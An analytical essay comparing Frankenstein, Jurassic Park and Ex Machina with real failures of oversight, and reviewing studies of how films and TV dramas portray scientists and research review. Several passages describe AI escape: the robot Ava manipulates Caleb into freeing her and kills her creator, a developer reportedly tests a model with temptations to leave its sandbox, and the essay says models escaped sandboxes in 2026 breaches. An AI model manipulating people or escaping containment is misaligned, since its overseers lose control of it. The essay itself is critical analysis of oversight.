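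When the creature opens its eyes, Victor finds it hideous and runs away. It has gone by the time he returns, and he is so relieved that he neither looks for it nor warns anyone. Nearly two years later it murders his little brother, and an innocent servant is tried and hanged for the crime. During the trial, Victor privately blames his own "curiosity and lawless devices" but says nothing about the creature, because he expects people to think he is mad.

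In *Frankenstein*, the creature becomes violent only after everyone who sees it, beginning with Victor, rejects it. A safety evaluation on the first night would probably have found nothing wrong, so Victor's worst mistake was to stop observing the creature.

Later the creature persuades Victor to make it a companion. This time Victor considers the risks before he finishes, but he does so alone and only after promising to make her. He fears that the pair might have children who threaten humanity, and that the second creature might not keep a promise the first one made on her behalf. He tears her apart, and the first creature takes revenge by killing his best friend and his wife.

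### The dinosaur count in Jurassic Park

In Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), the company InGen has bred dinosaurs for an island theme park. Its founder, John Hammond, accepts an inspection by outside experts because his investors are worried, but by then the animals already live there. The experts can suggest better ways to contain the dinosaurs, but the inspection comes too late for them to consider whether anyone should make them.

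Hammond's staff are confident because they have several safeguards. EBSCO's study guide *Jurassic Park by Michael Crichton* lists electric fences, a computer that tracks the animals and two biological barriers. All the dinosaurs are female, so they should not breed, and they should die without lysine, a nutrient the staff add to their food.

The computer reports 238 dinosaurs, the expected number. After a visitor finds a piece of eggshell, the mathematician Ian Malcolm asks the staff to search for 239, and the computer finds 239. He then asks for 300, and it finds 283, according to LitCharts' *Jurassic Park*, another study guide, or 292, according to Jurassic-Pedia's *Computer Tally (C/N)*, a page on a fan site.

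The programmer had made the count faster by letting the user enter an expected number, at which the search stopped. The result was therefore always:

count = the smaller of (the number searched for) and (the number the sensors could find)

A result of 238 meant that there were at least 238 dinosaurs, but the staff took it to mean exactly 238. The count could detect missing animals but not extra ones. The staff were worried about deaths and escapes, and nobody expected an all-female population to breed. But InGen's geneticist had filled gaps in the dinosaur DNA with frog DNA, which allowed some of the females to become male.

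The staff also trusted the count because the computer ran two surveys that looked for different things. As LitCharts points out, both searched only for the expected number of animals, and the system could not monitor 8% of the island. The same error could therefore get past both surveys.

The count is the most realistic test in the three stories. AI developers have a similar problem with saturated tests, because a perfect score establishes only the minimum a model can do.

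Malcolm had predicted that the park would fail because nobody can control a complex system. His argument is a more sweeping version of Perrow's about normal accidents, and it would not have helped an inspector much, since airports and hospitals are also complex and mostly work. Asking the computer to look for 239 dinosaurs was far more useful because it was a quick test that could have proved Malcolm wrong.

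### One owner, tester and judge in Ex Machina

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan Bateman runs a search-engine company and builds intelligent robots at his home, which visitors can reach only by helicopter. He invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to spend a week judging whether a robot called Ava can really think. Nathan is actually testing whether Ava can manipulate Caleb into helping her escape.

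The test is better designed than anything in the two novels. Nathan has decided in advance what would count as success, and Caleb cannot tailor his behavior to the test because he does not know what Nathan is measuring. Anthropic similarly invented situations to tempt Claude Opus 5.5 out of its sandbox. But Ava passes Nathan's test by starting to escape, and only Nathan can then stop the escape. While Nathan is drunk, Caleb reprograms the doors to unlock during a power cut, and Nathan finds out too late. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and Ava leaves Caleb locked in the house.

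Nathan owns the company, built Ava, designed the test and judges the result. Caleb is a research subject, though he appears to be a third-party evaluator. Nathan picked him by studying his internet searches, let him think he had won a staff competition, and had him sign a confidentiality agreement before explaining the work. An ethics board would have objected to all of this. A second engineer with the power to end the test might have saved Nathan's life, even if Nathan had treated people just as badly.

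*Who Makes AI?*, a report by Cave, Dihal and colleagues on AI researchers in popular film, describes Nathan as a man whose wealth and genius place him outside society's norms. It notes that he programs his robots with data his company gathered illegally.

### What researchers counted on screen

Researchers have watched large numbers of films and television episodes and recorded the same details about each, because three stories are too few to show what fiction is usually like.

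The sociologist Peter Weingart's *Chemists and their Craft in Fiction Film* (2006) draws on 222 films from eight decades. In 51% of them, science conflicted with ethical values, and about a fifth showed scientists working secretly in private basements. Chemists were more secretive than most, with over 40% of the films about chemistry showing research at home. Chemists' discoveries were harmless in about a quarter of the films and unintentionally dangerous in more than half, which leaves less than a quarter for deliberate harm. Many of the scientists in the wider sample were well-meaning, though some were naive about how powerful people would use their work.

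Weingart warns that these percentages describe his sample, not films in general. His team identified roughly 400 films about science and chose mainly those they could obtain. Students did most of the coding, using a form with about 120 categories, and the team rarely checked whether two people would code a film the same way. Whether a plot sets science against ethics is partly a matter of opinion, so another group might have counted noticeably more or fewer than 51%.

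Cave and colleagues chose their films more systematically. They started with 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, and found AI in 142. Of these, 86 showed AI researchers. There were 116 researchers in all, counting a few companies and robots. The team coded 38 of the 116 (33%) as geniuses, and all but one of these were male.

The University of Cambridge, where the team worked, publicised their argument that films such as *Iron Man* and *Ex Machina* present AI as the product of lone male geniuses. Those two films do, but the study's figures do not show how common this is, because they do not separate geniuses who worked alone from those who did not. A corporation made the AI in 32 of the 86 films (37%), and in ten of those no individual scientist was in charge. Military organisations made it in ten films. The study was mainly designed to compare the numbers of men and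 women, so it is a limited guide to how reckless the fictional researchers were.

Company scientists are also common in films about engineered life. *Frankenstein 2.0* (Meyer, Cserer and Schmidt, 2013) examined 35 films with links to synthetic biology, the design of new organisms. It counted eight scientists who worked independently and 18 who worked for an employer, although a couple of characters changed jobs and appear in both groups. Eight of the employees pursued their own projects against their employers' wishes. Meyer and colleagues think filmmakers are partly replacing the lone genius because real biology has moved into industry and now depends on teams.

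Television dramas usually portray medical research unfavourably. Mulder, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Portrayals of Medical Research in Prime-Time Dramas*, studied 170 episodes from 27 American medical and legal series broadcast between 2005 and 2025. They judged the portrayal unfavourable in 141 episodes (82.9%), favourable in 20 and neutral in nine. Oversight was a theme in 59 episodes, of which 53 presented bodies such as institutional review boards (IRBs) mainly as obstructive or political and six showed them mainly protecting people.

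Research in these dramas still tends to turn out well, with clear benefits in 58 episodes and clear harm in 27. The other endings were mixed or unresolved. The writers often treat a doctor who breaks the rules to save a patient as a hero, whereas Shelley treats Victor, who also worked without oversight, as a warning. Neither kind of story gives people much reason to value review.

Mulder and colleagues had one investigator recode a random tenth of the episodes, or 17. The kappa was 0.76, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Because most episodes were unfavourable, this corresponds to roughly 93% agreement, or about one disagreement in the 17. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and all the researchers worked in emergency medicine. People outside the profession might notice fewer slights against it. Three series supplied 77 of the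 episodes. The team chose only episodes with a substantial research plot and counted each equally, regardless of audience size.

### The stories beside real cases

Each row of this table pairs a feature of the stories with one documented case that fits it and one that does not.

| Feature | In fiction | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | A lone genius or, often, a company | He Jiankui, who led the project to edit babies' genes | Challenger, where NASA and Thiokol shared the decisions |
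| Secrecy | A hidden laboratory or island | Trinity, which the army concealed from people living downwind | The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, which scientists called for in public |
| Review | Absent, late or powerless | Google's outside council on AI, which never met | The Boeing 777-9, whose certification flights the FAA refused to authorise until it was satisfied |
| Warnings | The creator ignores them | OpenAI employees' emails about weak monitoring before the 2026 Hugging Face breach | Face recognition on Axon's cameras, which the company gave up in 2019 on its ethics board's advice |
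| Motive | Glory, love or money | Boeing's promise to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for the 737 MAX | Chernobyl, where engineers wanted to check a safety feature |
| First trial | Full scale, with nobody ready to stop it | TGN1412, which staff gave to volunteers about ten minutes apart | The later Russian trial of the same antibody, which began with a thousandth of the dose |
| Consequences | The creation ruins or kills its creator | He Jiankui, who went to prison | The Uber test car, after which prosecutors charged its operator but not the company |

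He Jiankui appears twice because he resembles Victor Frankenstein more closely than anyone else in the record, though unlike Victor he had a team and colleagues who knew his plans.

Most of the other failures are more like *Jurassic Park*. In the 2026 breaches, AI developers and their contractors relied on sandboxes that models could escape, much as Hammond's staff relied on a count that could not reveal extra dinosaurs. Several people had each done part of the work, and all shared a mistaken assumption.

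Secrecy also works differently in practice. Nathan hides Ava from everyone, whereas AI developers publish a great deal about their models, and outsiders have difficulty working out what they have omitted. A filmmaker could show a locked laboratory in a few seconds but would need much longer to explain how the warnings about the Shuttle's O-rings grew weaker as they passed up through NASA.

The table cannot show how often fiction gets a feature right, because each row has one case of each kind by design. A complete list of known cases would probably make the stories look more accurate than they are, because investigators mostly study failures.

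### Why drama favours a single culprit

The anthropologist Christopher Toumey (1992), in *The Moral Character of Mad Scientists*, argued that mad-scientist stories attack rational, secular science by locating its evil in the scientist's personality. He also argued that the scientists grew more amoral as filmmakers adapted nineteenth-century books, and that this had nothing to do with how real scientists were behaving. According to Weingart's summary, Toumey proposed that the characters changed because a film has to simplify a written text and because studios like to reuse a successful character in sequels.

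In Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein narrates most of the story and suffers terrible guilt, which is difficult to film. In *The Curse of Frankenstein* (1957), he murders an elderly professor for his brain. The studio then made several sequels about him, and he would have had no reason to build another creature in the second film if he had learned his lesson in the first.

John Hammond changed in the opposite direction. In Crichton's novel he is greedy and careless, and small dinosaurs kill him. In Steven Spielberg's 1993 film he is a kindly grandfather who survives. Toumey's claim was about older books, so Hammond does not refute it, but his case suggests that simplifying a character can also make him nicer. Weingart is somewhat more sceptical than Toumey about how much the medium explains, though he agrees that the film business helps these characters persist.

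A mistake that a group makes gradually is harder to turn into a story than one person's crime. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers got used to damaged O-rings over several years, and no one decided at any single meeting to risk seven lives. The screenwriter of a two-hour film would be tempted to focus on the teleconference the night before the launch and make one manager the villain. The audience would then understand the final decision but not why it had seemed normal to the people who made it.

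In *Jurassic Park*, Crichton came closer than most to describing an organisational accident, but he still added a culprit. The dinosaurs breed because of errors that several people share, but the fences fail because the programmer, Dennis Nedry, switches off the security systems so that he can steal embryos for a competitor. Nedry gives readers somebody to blame and an exact moment when the park starts to fail.

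A story with a culprit can also end with a punishment. Meyer and colleagues observe that independent scientists in the films they studied show no regret, and that their deaths may represent a kind of justice. Company scientists more often realise they have gone too far and try to destroy what they made. Responsibility is harder to assign when the real decision-maker is a corporation with no visible owner, such as the Umbrella company in the *Resident Evil* films.

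People look for a culprit after real accidents too, as Soviet officials did at first after Chernobyl. It is easier to blame a person than a procedure, so managers who know that none of them is like Nathan Bateman in *Ex Machina* may wrongly conclude that their company is safe.

### Whether the stories change beliefs

There is little evidence that fiction gives people such ideas or otherwise changes their beliefs about science. Weingart wrote in 2006 that "we know next to nothing" about how films affect attitudes to science. Mulder and colleagues worry that television dramas encourage mistrust of research, but they did not study viewers, and they acknowledge that such effects are only plausible.

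Crichton told an audience of American scientists not to worry about how they appear in films. According to Weingart, he argued that films portray every profession badly and that only 8 to 15% of Americans had seen *Jurassic Park*. The second point is not very reassuring, because 8% of Americans was about 20 million people, and many others know the story without having seen the film. Opinion polls are better evidence for his view, since Weingart says they repeatedly find high trust in science despite the mad scientists on screen. But nobody knows how much people would trust science without those films.

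Interviews can at least show how people use the stories. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* (Roberts, Archer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 17 interviews with 37 people, most of them interviewed with relatives. One woman compared genetically modified food to Frankenstein to explain why she disliked it. A man used the same comparison to make fun of people who fear such food. Another family, discussing the 2015 sequel *Jurassic World*, joked that the film's geneticist "really needs a visit from health and safety".

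The interviewees knew they were talking about fiction, and they used it to express their own opinions. Roberts and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results, including one of viewers of *The Simpsons*. These findings are good evidence against the idea that audiences simply believe what they see. The stories may still have some influence, since the woman who disliked modified food may have formed her opinion years earlier, partly from a film. The sample is also small, and only three interviews included a long discussion of a film or series. The interviewer worked in health care, which he thought might have made some people reluctant to speak freely.

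Claims about stronger effects mostly rest on opinion or memory. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* considered science fiction the greatest influence on how the public sees AI, and mentioned *The Terminator* most often. They know a lot about AI, but not necessarily about where other people's beliefs come from. Cave and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of women working in science and technology named Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, as a role model. Fox, the company behind the series, was involved in the survey, and women who already liked science may have been more likely to admire Scully.

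Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning people to watch *Ex Machina* or an unrelated thriller, then asking them a month later how much they trust AI companies and whom they would blame for an accident. None of the studies described here did this. Even such an experiment would measure the effect of only one film, which may be small for people who have watched fictional mad scientists since childhood.
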